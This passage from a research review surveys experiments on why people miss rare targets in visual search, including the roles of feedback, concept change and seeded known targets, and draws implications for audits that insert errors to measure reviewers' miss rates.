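Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many people who missed a target in these experiments had seen it. In a typical session, a person answers "absent" hundreds of times in a row, once every two or three seconds. When a target appears, they may press the usual key before they can stop themselves.

An experiment tested this idea with 20 volunteers in two groups. One group searched in the ordinary way, and the other could press a key during the next display to reverse the previous answer. Everyone saw 200 displays at a prevalence of 50%, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%, and knew whether prevalence was high, medium or low.

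The group with the correction key at first missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the targets at the three levels, much like the other group. Corrections reduced these miss rates to 4%, 10% and 10%. People used the key almost entirely to correct misses. Response times in the group without the key also suggested that people often knew they had made a mistake. They responded 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare target than just before it, even though nobody had told them about the miss.

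Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence doesn't affect the miss rate when people can correct themselves, and suggested that researchers might safely add targets to their experiments. An auditor could similarly argue that a reviewer who can reopen an item just after passing it would have the same miss rate at any prevalence, so the miss rate on seeded errors would need no correction.

The data don't support such a strong conclusion. Even after corrections, people missed 10% of targets at the lowest prevalence and 4% at the highest. This difference was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, and each saw only 20 targets in the low-prevalence block. The group's false alarm rate also fell from 0.80% to 0.03%, which implies that c still rose by about 0.75. That estimate is very uncertain because 0.03% is only about three false alarms.

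Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). They let people correct their answers in more demanding searches, including searches of imitation baggage, and the prevalence effect persisted. The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. In Fleck and Mitroff's displays the objects did not overlap, and a person who looked at a hammer would probably recognise it. A knife under a tangle of cables is harder to see, and a person who never noticed it would not know that their answer needed correcting.

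Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment at 98% prevalence is another reason to doubt that fast, habitual responses are the main cause. If repeating an answer made people give it too quickly, they should have been unusually quick to answer "present". They were not, but their rare "absent" answers became much slower.

Motor slips are still a plausible explanation for some results, such as misses of a horizontal line among vertical ones. Chen and Howe accept this explanation only in some circumstances. The explanation probably matters little for a reviewer who spends several minutes on a document. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that such slips cause many misses in radiology, where they estimated that a typical reading takes 30 to 90 seconds.

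### Failing to look and failing to recognise

If people are mostly unaware of missing a target, then most misses are either search errors, in which they never looked at the target, or identification errors, in which they looked at it but didn't recognise it. Eye-tracking can distinguish the two.

In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), Hout, Walenchok and colleagues had people look for two kinds of target, teddy bears and butterflies, one of which appeared much more often than the other. Half the displays contained a target, so people could not fall into the habit of answering "absent". They still missed a larger share of the rare targets. Even when they looked directly at a rare target, they failed to detect it on 12% to 34% of trials, depending on the experiment.

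In other experiments in the series, pictures appeared one after another at a fixed pace, and people answered only when the sequence had ended. Nobody could stop early, yet the effect remained, so quitting too soon can't be the only cause. But this design can't show how much quitting contributes to ordinary searches, because overall prevalence stayed at 50% and only one kind of target was rare.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues summarise the eye-tracking research as finding that people often never look directly at the rare targets they miss. When they do look at one, they are more likely to mistake it for a distractor than when targets are common. Their eyes also take longer to land on a rare target, and they take longer to recognise it.

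Chad Peltier and Mark Becker found in 2016 that people spend less time examining each object when targets are rare. Although people are also slower to recognise a target when targets are rare, both results make sense if low prevalence moves the starting point for evidence towards the "distractor" bound. Searchers would then reject distractors faster and accept targets more slowly. Guided Search 6 and *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* both describe this shift in starting point.

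The balance between the two errors depends heavily on the task. *No stone unturned* found no sign that people gave up early. In its experiments, people used a mouse to turn virtual cubes with a letter on each face, looking for a T among Ls. One group had a T in 10% of the displays, the other in 50%. With four cubes, the odds of missing a T were about twice as high in the 10% group as in the 50% group. With eight cubes, they were about 2.4 times as high.

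Both groups uncovered about 95% of the faces when there was no T, and they turned the cubes at the same speed. When people missed a T, it had been visible in about 92% of cases in the low-prevalence group and 96% in the high-prevalence group. Almost all the misses therefore seem to be identification errors. But the experiments did not track eye movements, and they counted a face as revealed if it was on the screen for a quarter of a second, so some people may have turned a T into view while looking at another cube.

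These searches also took far too long for the motor explanation to apply. In pilot tests, a full inspection took about 20 seconds with four cubes and 40 seconds with eight, so participants were not answering in a rhythm.

*No stone unturned* suggests that people who searched by turning cubes were thorough because they found it hard to remember which faces they had checked. People looking at a still picture can easily feel that they have seen everything. Reviewers who have to open files one at a time may be more like the people turning cubes, while those who skim a single long page may be more like people looking at a picture. A record showing that the first kind of reviewer opened every file would be of little use in estimating how many flaws they missed.

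### How d′ can stay the same when people look at less

If people often fail to look at rare targets, it seems odd that d′ doesn't fall, because someone who examines less of a display should be worse at telling whether it contains a target.

The hit rate and the false alarm rate both describe whole displays, so each combines the effects of looking and recognising. Looking at fewer objects lowers d′. A stricter criterion for each object can raise d′, because it cuts false alarms sharply but affects only the targets that the person looks at. These two effects can cancel out, leaving d′ unchanged.

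Fleck and Mitroff's results for the group without a correction key show how this could happen. Between 50% and 2% prevalence, hits fell from 90% to 69% and false alarms from 0.70% to 0.06%. These figures give a d′ of 3.7 at both levels, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. Fleck and Mitroff did not track eye movements, so the next table uses an invented split between looking and recognising that matches their totals. It assumes false alarms are proportional to the number of objects examined.

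| | Targets looked at | Recognised once looked at | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% prevalence | 93% | 97% | 90% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| Quitting sooner only | 75% | 97% | 73% | 0.56% | 3.1 |
| Stricter criterion only | 93% | 92% | 86% | 0.07% | 4.2 |
| Both, at 2% prevalence | 75% | 92% | 69% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

In the last row, the searcher misses 31 of every 100 targets and never looks at 25 of those 31. A standard analysis would still show constant sensitivity and a stricter criterion, which could wrongly suggest that the searcher saw those 25 targets and wanted more evidence before reporting them.

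The two changes need not cancel. With the unequal spreads that Wolfe reports for baggage screening, measured d′ should rise as the criterion becomes stricter. In Fleck and Mitroff's data, z(hit rate) and z(false alarm rate) fell by equal amounts, but the false alarm rates come from only about seven, four and six false alarms at the three prevalences, so a few more or fewer would change that result. The meta-analysis is compatible with modest changes in sensitivity in either direction. Caruso and colleagues expect the difference in a new study to lie between −0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations.

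Constant d′ is therefore a convenient approximation for an auditor, but it may hold in some kinds of review and not in others. If removing the seeds mainly made a reviewer skip more of each document, d′ would fall, and a formula that kept it fixed could give the wrong miss rate even if it predicted false alarms perfectly.

### Mind wandering

Dewis and colleagues proposed that people might also look at a target without recognising it because they are thinking about something else. Long runs of displays without a target are boring, and bored people's minds tend to wander.

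In one online experiment, people searched for a T of a particular colour among 15 Ls. The analysis included 60 people. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 of them and in 50% for the other 33. Each person completed 1,420 searches. After a quarter of the searches, they were asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They received no feedback, because learning about a mistake might have influenced their answers.

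People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and the loss was greater in the low-prevalence group. Dewis and colleagues then compared statistical models of accuracy on displays with a target. The best model included mind wandering but not prevalence. The data favoured it by about eight or ten to one over models that included both, and by more than a thousand to one over models without mind wandering. They still concluded that prevalence probably has some direct effect as well, because the evidence against one was weak and two decades of research suggest that it exists.

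The researchers were right to be cautious, because the models with and without prevalence were practically tied on their other measure, how well each model would predict new data. The design also made the effect of mind wandering easier to detect than that of prevalence. Each person reported both focused and wandering searches, so the researchers could compare those searches within the same person, but they could study prevalence only by comparing two groups of about 30.

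The false alarms are a bigger problem for mind wandering as the main explanation. When people's minds wandered, they missed more targets and raised more false alarms, as expected from a loss of sensitivity. Low prevalence increased misses but reduced false alarms. People also took slightly longer to answer "absent" when their minds had wandered, whereas low prevalence made those answers faster. Mind wandering alone therefore can't explain the fewer false alarms and faster answers at low prevalence.

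It is also unclear how much low prevalence increased mind wandering. The low-prevalence group reported mind wandering reliably more often after displays with a target, but not after displays without one. Participants couldn't know in advance which kind of display was coming, so boredom should have affected both. Perhaps finding or missing a target influenced what people said about their thoughts.

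Mind wandering could still add to the misses caused by the two thresholds. Dewis and colleagues think they may have underestimated it, because asking participants every few displays whether they are paying attention tends to bring their attention back. They also note that a T is easy to spot even while daydreaming, but a weapon hidden in luggage may not be. If seeds keep a reviewer interested, removing them could reduce sensitivity as well as make the criterion stricter, and the ordinary miss rate would then be higher than a criterion shift alone would make it.

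### Attempts to reduce the effect

If people miss rare targets because they hurry, slowing them down should help. Wolfe and colleagues tested this in the 2007 experiments by giving people "speeding tickets" when they answered too fast. People slowed down but still missed many of the rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people might have waited before starting to search, or might have been distracted by watching their speed. Caruso and colleagues, however, cite other work in which a forced delay reduced the criterion shift. Extra time probably helps only if people use it to examine the display.

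Kunar and colleagues split each set of objects in two and separated the halves in space, in time or both. People still missed rare targets, even though the split might have encouraged them to search each half properly.

A different instruction worked much better. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with about 40 people each, in which people had to pick the object most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. This greatly reduced the effect. The instruction gives people something to find every time, so they have less reason to give up early. They also don't have to decide whether the best candidate is good enough to count as a target, which is the decision that a strict criterion affects. The drawback is that somebody must check a candidate from every display, including those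 with no target.

A second look may also help, depending on why the person missed the target the first time. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) distinguishes misses caused by bad luck from misses caused by something about the display or the target, which a person will probably repeat if the same display comes up again. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost entirely due to luck, while faint targets are more likely to be missed every time they appear. In an audit, obvious inserted errors could therefore make a second review look more effective than it would be for subtle natural flaws, even if both reviews took place at natural prevalence.

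## When the effect disappears or reverses

The low-prevalence effect can disappear when people don't get trial-level feedback, which means being told after each answer whether it was right. It can even reverse, so that people become more willing to call something a target as targets become rarer. Volunteers in laboratory experiments often get this feedback, but most people who review text or AI outputs get very little of it. If the effect reverses, inserting errors would make a reviewer less willing to flag something as an error, and the measured miss rate would be too high instead of too low.

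### Categories that widen as their members become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. The students got no feedback on their answers.

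The first group judged the dots the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group came to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, mostly dots near the middle of the range. This widening of a category as its members become rare is called prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, the criterion becomes looser.

The shift appeared even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become less common, when the drop was sudden, and when they asked people to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who were most consistent. In another version, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and people became less willing to call the middle dots blue. That version is the closest to an audit, which also makes targets more common.

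The same thing happened with 800 computer-generated faces. As threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of the total, people began to judge more of the other faces as threatening.

In the last experiment, Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short written proposals for experiments. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. The share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for half the students and fell to about 4% for the rest. By the end, the students who saw the share fall were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

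These shifts are hard to compare with the low-prevalence effect. Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, because there is no correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue or a dubious experiment should go ahead. They measured how much more the answers changed over the session in the falling-prevalence group than in the stable-prevalence group. The regression coefficients were 12.5 for the dots, 4.8 for the faces and 5.1 for the proposals. All three differ clearly from zero, but they don't convert into miss rates. The materials also had different scales, so the coefficients don't show that the shift was largest for colour.

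The proposals averaged 25 words, so a student could take in a whole one at a glance. Someone checking a ten-page report also has to find the doubtful sentence, and a broader idea of what counts as a flaw doesn't help if they skim past it. Concept change probably matters most when a reviewer has to judge borderline cases, such as whether a summary is misleading, and least when the flaw is a plain arithmetic error.

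### The same judgements with and without feedback

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues had people judge blue and purple dots twice, once with feedback after each trial and once without. Each time, 50% of the first 200 dots and 10% of the next 400 came from the blue half of the color range. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue once blue dots were rare, and even rejected some of the bluest. Without feedback, they called more dots blue. Their sensitivity hardly changed either way.

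A second experiment replaced the colours with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. With feedback, people again became stricter when rounded shapes were rare. Without feedback, people who had not yet done the feedback version became looser, but people who had already done it kept the strict criterion they had just learned.

Experiments with more realistic material have confirmed that feedback makes people stricter when targets are rare, but their results without feedback are less consistent. In face matching, people decide whether two photographs show the same person, and the targets are the mismatched pairs. Caruso and colleagues report that Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018) found that people missed more of the rare mismatches only when they received feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) describe that study's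 results without feedback as a small shift toward a looser criterion. They add that another face-matching experiment without feedback also found a looser criterion, while *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity cards, found no significant change.

In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), hundreds of people used a phone app to classify pictures of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. With feedback, they were less willing to call a lesion melanoma when 20% of the pictures showed melanoma than when 50% did. Without feedback, c, which measures this reluctance, was 0.34 at 50% prevalence and 0.31 at 20%, a difference that could easily be chance.

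The 2025 experiment by Lyu and colleagues compared 25 novices with 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, who looked for blast cells in images of blood. When prevalence fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast if they received feedback, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. Among novices who did the task without feedback first, the criterion (c) went from 0.04 to −0.09, which is slightly more lenient.

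Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people dashboard-camera clips, each lasting a third of a second, and asked whether they had seen a hazard. Three groups of 16 people received different feedback.

| Feedback | Miss rate at 50% prevalence | Miss rate at 4% | c at 50% | c at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
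| Only after a miss | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The miss rate more than doubled with full feedback. Without feedback it rose by only three percentage points, which was not significant, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) combined these data with drivers' ratings of how dangerous each clip looked. People also missed more of the most dangerous hazards when hazards were rare.

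### Why feedback might change the direction

Lyu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people keep track of the answers they give and, if they receive feedback, of the errors they make. Suppose a reviewer misses 16% of flaws and wrongly flags 16% of sound items. If 50 of 100 items are flawed, the reviewer makes 8 misses and 8 false alarms. If only 10 are flawed, the reviewer makes about 2 misses and 14 false alarms. With feedback, the reviewer can see that most of the errors are false alarms and will probably start flagging fewer items.

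Without feedback, the reviewer can notice only that they now flag about 23 items in 100 instead of 50. They might rightly conclude that flaws have become rarer. But they might also suspect that they have become too lenient, and start flagging more doubtful items to compensate.

Albrecht and Spektor's neural network in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* fits the first half of this explanation. They gave the small network the correct answers during training, a form of feedback, while one of two categories became rare. In a test where that category was rare, the network recognised 61% of its members and nearly all members of the common one.

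Range–frequency theory, which holds that people judge each item by comparing it with others they have seen, may also explain concept change. A dot at the midpoint of the range is bluer than about 50% of the dots when half are blue, but bluer than about 94% when only 6% are blue, so it then seems to belong with the blue ones. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study in which Levari also made the rare category more extreme, so that doubtful items stood out less, and concept change shrank or disappeared.

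These explanations have different implications for which errors to insert. If reviewers react to how often they flag something, the number of inserted errors matters. If they compare items with each other, the severity of those errors matters too, because blatant ones could make a borderline natural flaw look acceptable.

### Searches that show the effect without feedback

If feedback matters because it reveals how rare targets are, people who learn this in some other way should also become stricter, and in some experiments they did. Lyu and colleagues describe an earlier study of blood cells in which researchers gave novices and professionals no feedback but told them the prevalence before each block of images. Both groups were stricter when blast cells were rare. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers also received no feedback but knew roughly how common the tools were, and they missed more of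 the rare ones.

But knowing that targets are rare isn't always enough to produce the effect. People who searched for road hazards without feedback knew that hazards would be "relatively rare" in the low-prevalence session, yet their miss rate barely rose. Some of the students Levari and colleagues tested were told that blue dots would become less common, and they still became looser. A general warning may have less influence than seeing one's own errors hundreds of times. Caruso and colleagues point to research in which delaying feedback disrupted implicit learning, and suggest that people may develop the low-prevalence effect without consciously adopting a strategy.

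Warning people about the effect may not help either. In another experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, in which everyone received feedback, people missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%. Half of them had read beforehand that people often miss rare events, but the warning did not significantly reduce the effect.

Whether the effect appears without feedback may also depend on the kind of target. Lyu and colleagues note that people who are sure of their judgements can work out the prevalence without feedback. Someone who finds a gun in a bag knows it is a gun, and after a few hundred bags has a fair idea of how rare guns are, but someone who calls a dot blue can't be sure they were right. Being sure of the target could explain why Dewis and colleagues found the low-prevalence effect without feedback when people searched for a T among Ls.

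However, Cox (2026) found a different result in a similar search, for a T among Ls. The conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared prevalences of 80% and 20%. With feedback, people missed more targets at the lower prevalence and gave up sooner when they found nothing. Without feedback, neither misses nor search times changed reliably, but false alarms increased. Targets may not have been rare enough to raise misses, since Cox's lower prevalence was 20% and Dewis and colleagues used 10%, but that would not explain the extra false alarms.

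The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues gives a better idea of what usually happens in visual search. The criterion shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies with trial-level feedback than in studies without it. The confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the difference could be anywhere from very small to larger than the average shift. The estimate also comes mostly from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

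Even so, the effect did not generally disappear without feedback. Judging by the numbers of comparisons in the analyses, 34 of the 62 had no feedback, 22 had trial-level feedback and 6 had feedback after each block. If every comparison counts equally, an average shift of 1.80 implies about 1.5 without feedback and 2.4 with trial-level feedback. This calculation is rough because the meta-analysis weighted the comparisons unequally, but it suggests that people searching without feedback usually become stricter when targets are rare, and that the reversals come mainly from tasks in which people judge one item at a time.

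Reviewing a document combines both kinds of task, because the reviewer has to search for possible flaws and then decide whether each one is serious enough to report. The searching could produce a low-prevalence effect even without feedback, while the judging could produce no effect or a reversed one. The net effect probably depends on whether the typical flaw is hard to find or hard to classify.

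### Feedback during an audit

Some auditors tell reviewers immediately when they have missed an inserted error. This trial-level feedback is one-sided because the auditor usually knows the right answer only for the inserted errors, so reviewers hear about missed flaws but not about false alarms.

The road-hazard group that received feedback only after misses closely resembles reviewers who are told when they miss an inserted error. That group missed 16.1% of hazards at 50% prevalence. The group without feedback missed 26.6% at 4% prevalence, which is closer to ordinary reviewing. An auditor who used the first figure to estimate the second would be about ten percentage points too low. Without feedback, the miss rate at 50% prevalence was 23.6%, so using that figure instead would give an estimate only three points too low. The two groups were made up of different people, and some of the gap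 between them may be chance, but it is a good reason not to reveal misses while measuring the miss rate.

Revealing the seeds also tells reviewers how common they are, which may influence their later work. In the experiment on skin lesions, people were more willing to report a target after a block with feedback at 50% prevalence, and less willing after one at 20%. The shift remained when the blocks were more than two hours apart, and Wolfe found no sign that it faded with time. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one.

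An auditor could give reviewers feedback only in a summary at the end. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that feedback after each block changed the criterion shift, but all six of their estimates came from one publication, which is too little evidence to show that summaries are harmless.

If reviewers get no feedback at all, the auditor can't assume that the seeded miss rate is too low. The table starts with a reviewer who misses 20% of the seeds and applies the shifts in c from three experiments without trial-level feedback, keeping d′ fixed.

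| Experiment | Prevalence | Change in c | Predicted miss rate without seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, novices with no earlier feedback block | 50% to 20% | −0.13 | 17% |
| Road hazards | 50% to 4% | +0.13 | 24% |
| Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools | 50% to 2% | +0.8 | 48% |

The first two shifts are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The third is large and comes from the only task of the three that required people to search through many objects.

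Reviewers may also keep using the criterion they started with. In the blood-cell experiment, 12 novices and 12 professionals first worked with feedback, ending at a prevalence of 20%. Feedback then stopped and prevalence went back up to 50%, much as it would if an auditor quietly began inserting errors. Both groups kept a strict criterion for all 120 images at the higher prevalence. The professionals who started without feedback were also strict from the start. Lyu and colleagues think this may reflect habits from work in which blast cells are rare.

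If reviewers of AI outputs are equally slow to adjust, a short audit without feedback could measure something close to their ordinary miss rate, even with many inserted errors. A longer audit would give them more time to adjust. The students who judged dots for Levari and colleagues did adjust without feedback when blue dots became more common, but over 1,000 dots.

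## Experiments that add extra targets to a stream of rare ones

Most of the experiments described so far compared searches for common targets with searches for rare ones. An audit differs slightly because it adds seeds while leaving the natural flaws as rare as before. In a few experiments, researchers have copied this arrangement by adding known targets to a stream of rare ones, then counted how many of the original targets people found.

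### Artificial signals and bursts of common targets

In 1964, long before anyone named the low-prevalence effect, the psychologist Robert Wilkinson wrote about artificial signals as an aid to inspection. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cites Colquhoun and Baddeley for the finding that people detect rare signals less often. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley varied how frequent signals were during training. People who had trained with frequent signals and then kept watch for rare ones detected fewer as the watch went on. Colquhoun and Baddeley suggested that training had led people to expect too many signals, and that this expectation gradually faded. If so, seeds could influence a reviewer for a while after the auditor stops inserting them.

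Wolfe, Horowitz and their colleagues tried something similar with still images in the seventh experiment of their 2007 paper. Volunteers looked for guns and knives in simulated baggage X-rays. As Chen and Howe describe it, they practised on 300 images, half of them with a weapon, and then searched 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback. The researchers interrupted this stream with ten bursts of 40 images at 50% prevalence, with feedback. About 16% of the images in the stream and bursts combined contained a weapon.

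People's miss rate was no higher in the 2% stream than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms than people usually do at low prevalence, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had loosened their criterion. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people used the bursts to judge how common weapons were, because only the bursts came with feedback. An auditor who measured the miss rate in the bursts would have got the right figure for the 2% stream, but the wrong one for a session without bursts.

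It is unclear how long such an effect lasts. Chen and Howe cite studies in which it wore off within a few dozen images, but in Wolfe's skin-lesion experiments the effect of a feedback block was still present after a gap of more than two hours. Both could be true if the looser criterion fades as people search more images, rather than simply with time.

In the experiments described earlier, Chen and Howe kept prevalence high throughout because they expected the effect of bursts to wear off. Raising prevalence from 4% to 44% meant adding about 71 images with a target for every 100 original images. In the first experiment, the odds were about nine to one that people found more of the original targets than under the ordinary two-reader procedure, and six to one that they raised more false alarms. In the second, where the imitation tumours were easy to confuse with the background, false alarms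 almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to propose a clinical trial of added images in breast screening, but decided against it.

### Known targets scattered through the stream

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) inserted known targets one at a time throughout the search, much as some airport systems project fictitious weapons into images of real bags. Their four experiments are the closest laboratory match to a seeded audit.

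In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with 12 letters in each display. Everyone completed a control block of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, without feedback. They also completed a block with the same mix of 250 displays plus 50 extra ones. For 50 of the students, the extra displays all contained a T and appeared at random points, raising overall prevalence from 10% to 25%. The other 52 saw the extra displays together halfway through, and half of these contained a T, so prevalence rose to about 17%. After each extra display with a T, a red circle marked the letter for three seconds.

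Becker and his colleagues scored only the original 250 displays. Students found more of the original Ts when there were extra ones, and the gain was about the same whether the extra Ts were scattered or came in a single burst. They also took longer to answer that there was no T, 2.99 seconds on average instead of 2.76. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition and did not change noticeably.

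The targets added in that experiment were all the same kind as the original ones. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for two targets at once, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. Each appeared in 15 of 150 displays. The researchers then added 50 displays with a target and varied the split between Ts and Os. The table gives the gain for each type of target, measured in standard deviations of people's individual gains.

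| Share of the added targets that were of this type | Prevalence of this type without added targets | Prevalence of this type with added targets | Gain in hit rate on the original targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 10% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 10% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 10% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

The gain generally grew with the number of matching targets. (The figure for 50% is somewhat flattering, because Becker and colleagues pooled both letters for that group, and averaging over twice as many displays reduces the noise.) There was a small loss for a type that never appeared among the added targets. This could be chance, but it would make sense if people keep track of each type separately. Adding 50 displays with a T makes Os a smaller share of what people see, even though the number of Os is the same.

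The students again took slightly longer over displays without a target. If they had used that time to search everything more thoroughly, they should have found more of both letters. The third experiment used eye-tracking to find out why they didn't find more of both.

The experiment had 32 students, larger displays of 24 letters, and added targets that were 80% one letter and 20% the other. The hit rate for the original targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. When there was no target, people looked at about 16.5 letters before giving up in the control block and 16.8 in the block with added targets, a difference well within chance, and they were no slower with added targets. So the quitting threshold seems not to have moved in this experiment.

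The added targets changed where people looked. In roughly the first 12 places they looked, students who mostly saw added Os preferred Qs, and those who mostly saw added Ts preferred Ls. Search errors fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of displays with a target. The overall hit rates imply that identification errors fell from about 14.2% to 11.9%, which was not a significant change. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from people looking at targets they would otherwise never have looked at.

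Psychologists call it guidance when people direct their attention to objects that share features with what they expect to find. Guidance is separate from the two thresholds in Wolfe and Van Wert's model. A searcher can examine the same number of objects and demand the same evidence from each, yet find more targets by examining likelier objects first. This is a problem for audits because seeds could change the reviewer's miss rate without changing their total reading time.

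### Seeds without feedback

In the first three experiments, participants received feedback on every added target, so the feedback might have caused the gains. The fourth experiment repeated the 80/20 version of the two-letter search with 81 students, and only about half received feedback on the added targets. For the others, nothing distinguished the added displays from the original ones, so this condition is the closest to an audit that reviewers don't know about.

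Averaged over both groups, the hit rate on the original targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. It rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that made up 80% of the added targets, and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other letter, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain did not depend reliably on feedback. Students who got feedback improved on both letters, while those who didn't improved on the frequently added letter but practically not at all on the rarely added one.

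Becker and colleagues concluded that added targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. Feedback may help a little by ensuring that people notice every added target. Without it, they miss about 30% of them, and a missed target can't make targets seem more common. The group with feedback also had a higher overall hit rate, 75.1% compared with 68.0%. Becker and colleagues attribute this to motivation, but the advantage was not reliably larger in the block with added targets than in the control block, where neither group got feedback, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

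These figures are consistent with the curve from the earlier experiments on rare tools, in which z(hit rate) changed by about 0.2 for each unit of the log odds against a target. The prevalence of the frequently added letter rose from 10% to 27.5%, a change of 1.23 units, and z(hit rate) rose by 0.26, or 0.21 per unit. The agreement is partly luck, because such estimates are noisy, but it suggests that adding targets to a stream has about the same effect as making the original targets more common.

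It is harder to say whether the added targets raised sensitivity or loosened the criterion. Becker and colleagues lean towards sensitivity, because hits rose while false alarms did not, and the guidance they found supports this interpretation. But they acknowledge that false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ or c. If people in the eye-tracking experiment had a false alarm rate of 1%, a looser criterion that raised hits from 68.0% to 75.6% would have raised false alarms to about 1.8%, or roughly one more per person in 120 displays without a target. The experiment could easily have failed to detect that increase.

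The gain without feedback fits the earlier suggestion that people can learn how common targets are without being told, as long as they can be sure of the ones they find. Seeds may therefore change a reviewer's behaviour even if the auditor keeps them secret.

### False feedback about misses

If perceived prevalence is what matters, researchers should be able to reduce misses without adding any targets. Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012) did this in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* by falsely telling people, on 20% of the displays without a target, that they had missed one. People then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, as they would with a looser criterion. They also earned points for correct answers and lost them for mistakes, so the false feedback may have worked partly through the reward.

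*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* removed the points. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, and the researchers had superimposed a cancerous mass on 20 of them. A control group got no feedback. After each block, people in a second group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing around 40%. People in a third group read that they were missing around 16.5%. Everyone in a group got the same figures, whatever their real performance.

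The second group missed fewer cancers than the control group, raised more false alarms and took longer over mammograms without cancer. The two groups had about the same d′. The third group, who believed they were doing well, performed like the control group. Everyone could correct an answer on the next image, so accidental responses alone don't explain the control group's extra misses.

In a follow-up with 40 people, the false messages also covered false alarms, and gave rates of 15% to 18% when most people's were 5%. People who got these messages raised more false alarms than the control group, and any reduction in their misses was too small to distinguish from chance. Telling reviewers about both kinds of error therefore does not reliably keep their criterion from shifting.

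Schwark, MacDonald and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search*, ran a search with no targets. People's answers followed much the same pattern as in searches with targets, where they said "present" more often when they thought targets were common. Some hits in an experiment with added targets may therefore be guesses by people who think a target is likely. In all four of Becker's experiments, people only pressed a button for "present" or "absent", so a correct guess would count as a find. Chen and Howe's volunteers had to click on the target itself, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

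Motivation can also change the miss rate on its own. In the letter-search experiment of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback*, people who had signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer rare targets and had a higher d′. Among people searching mammograms, a pledge made no difference, but reading a passage about how the research might save lives reduced misses. Prevalence was 4% in all these groups.

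### Scored images in a labelling contest

Companies that pay people to label data for AI systems often check the labellers' work by mixing in items whose answers are already known. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested how the mix affects the labels on the other items.

The 290 annotators worked on DiagnosUs, a crowdsourcing platform where people compete for small prizes by classifying medical images. They had to decide whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells. Two-thirds of the images were treated as unlabelled, meaning annotators got no feedback on them, and 20% of these showed blasts. The remaining third were scored images, on which annotators got feedback and which determined their place on the leaderboard. For half the groups, 20% of the scored images showed blasts, and for the other half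 50% did. Annotators could not tell whether an image was scored until they had answered.

When 20% of the scored images were blasts, individual annotators missed 35% to 40% of the unlabelled blasts and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. Raising the share of blasts in the scored images to 50% increased the overall prevalence only from 20% to 30%, but annotators then missed fewer of the unlabelled blasts and raised more false alarms, and their mistakes were split much more evenly between the two.

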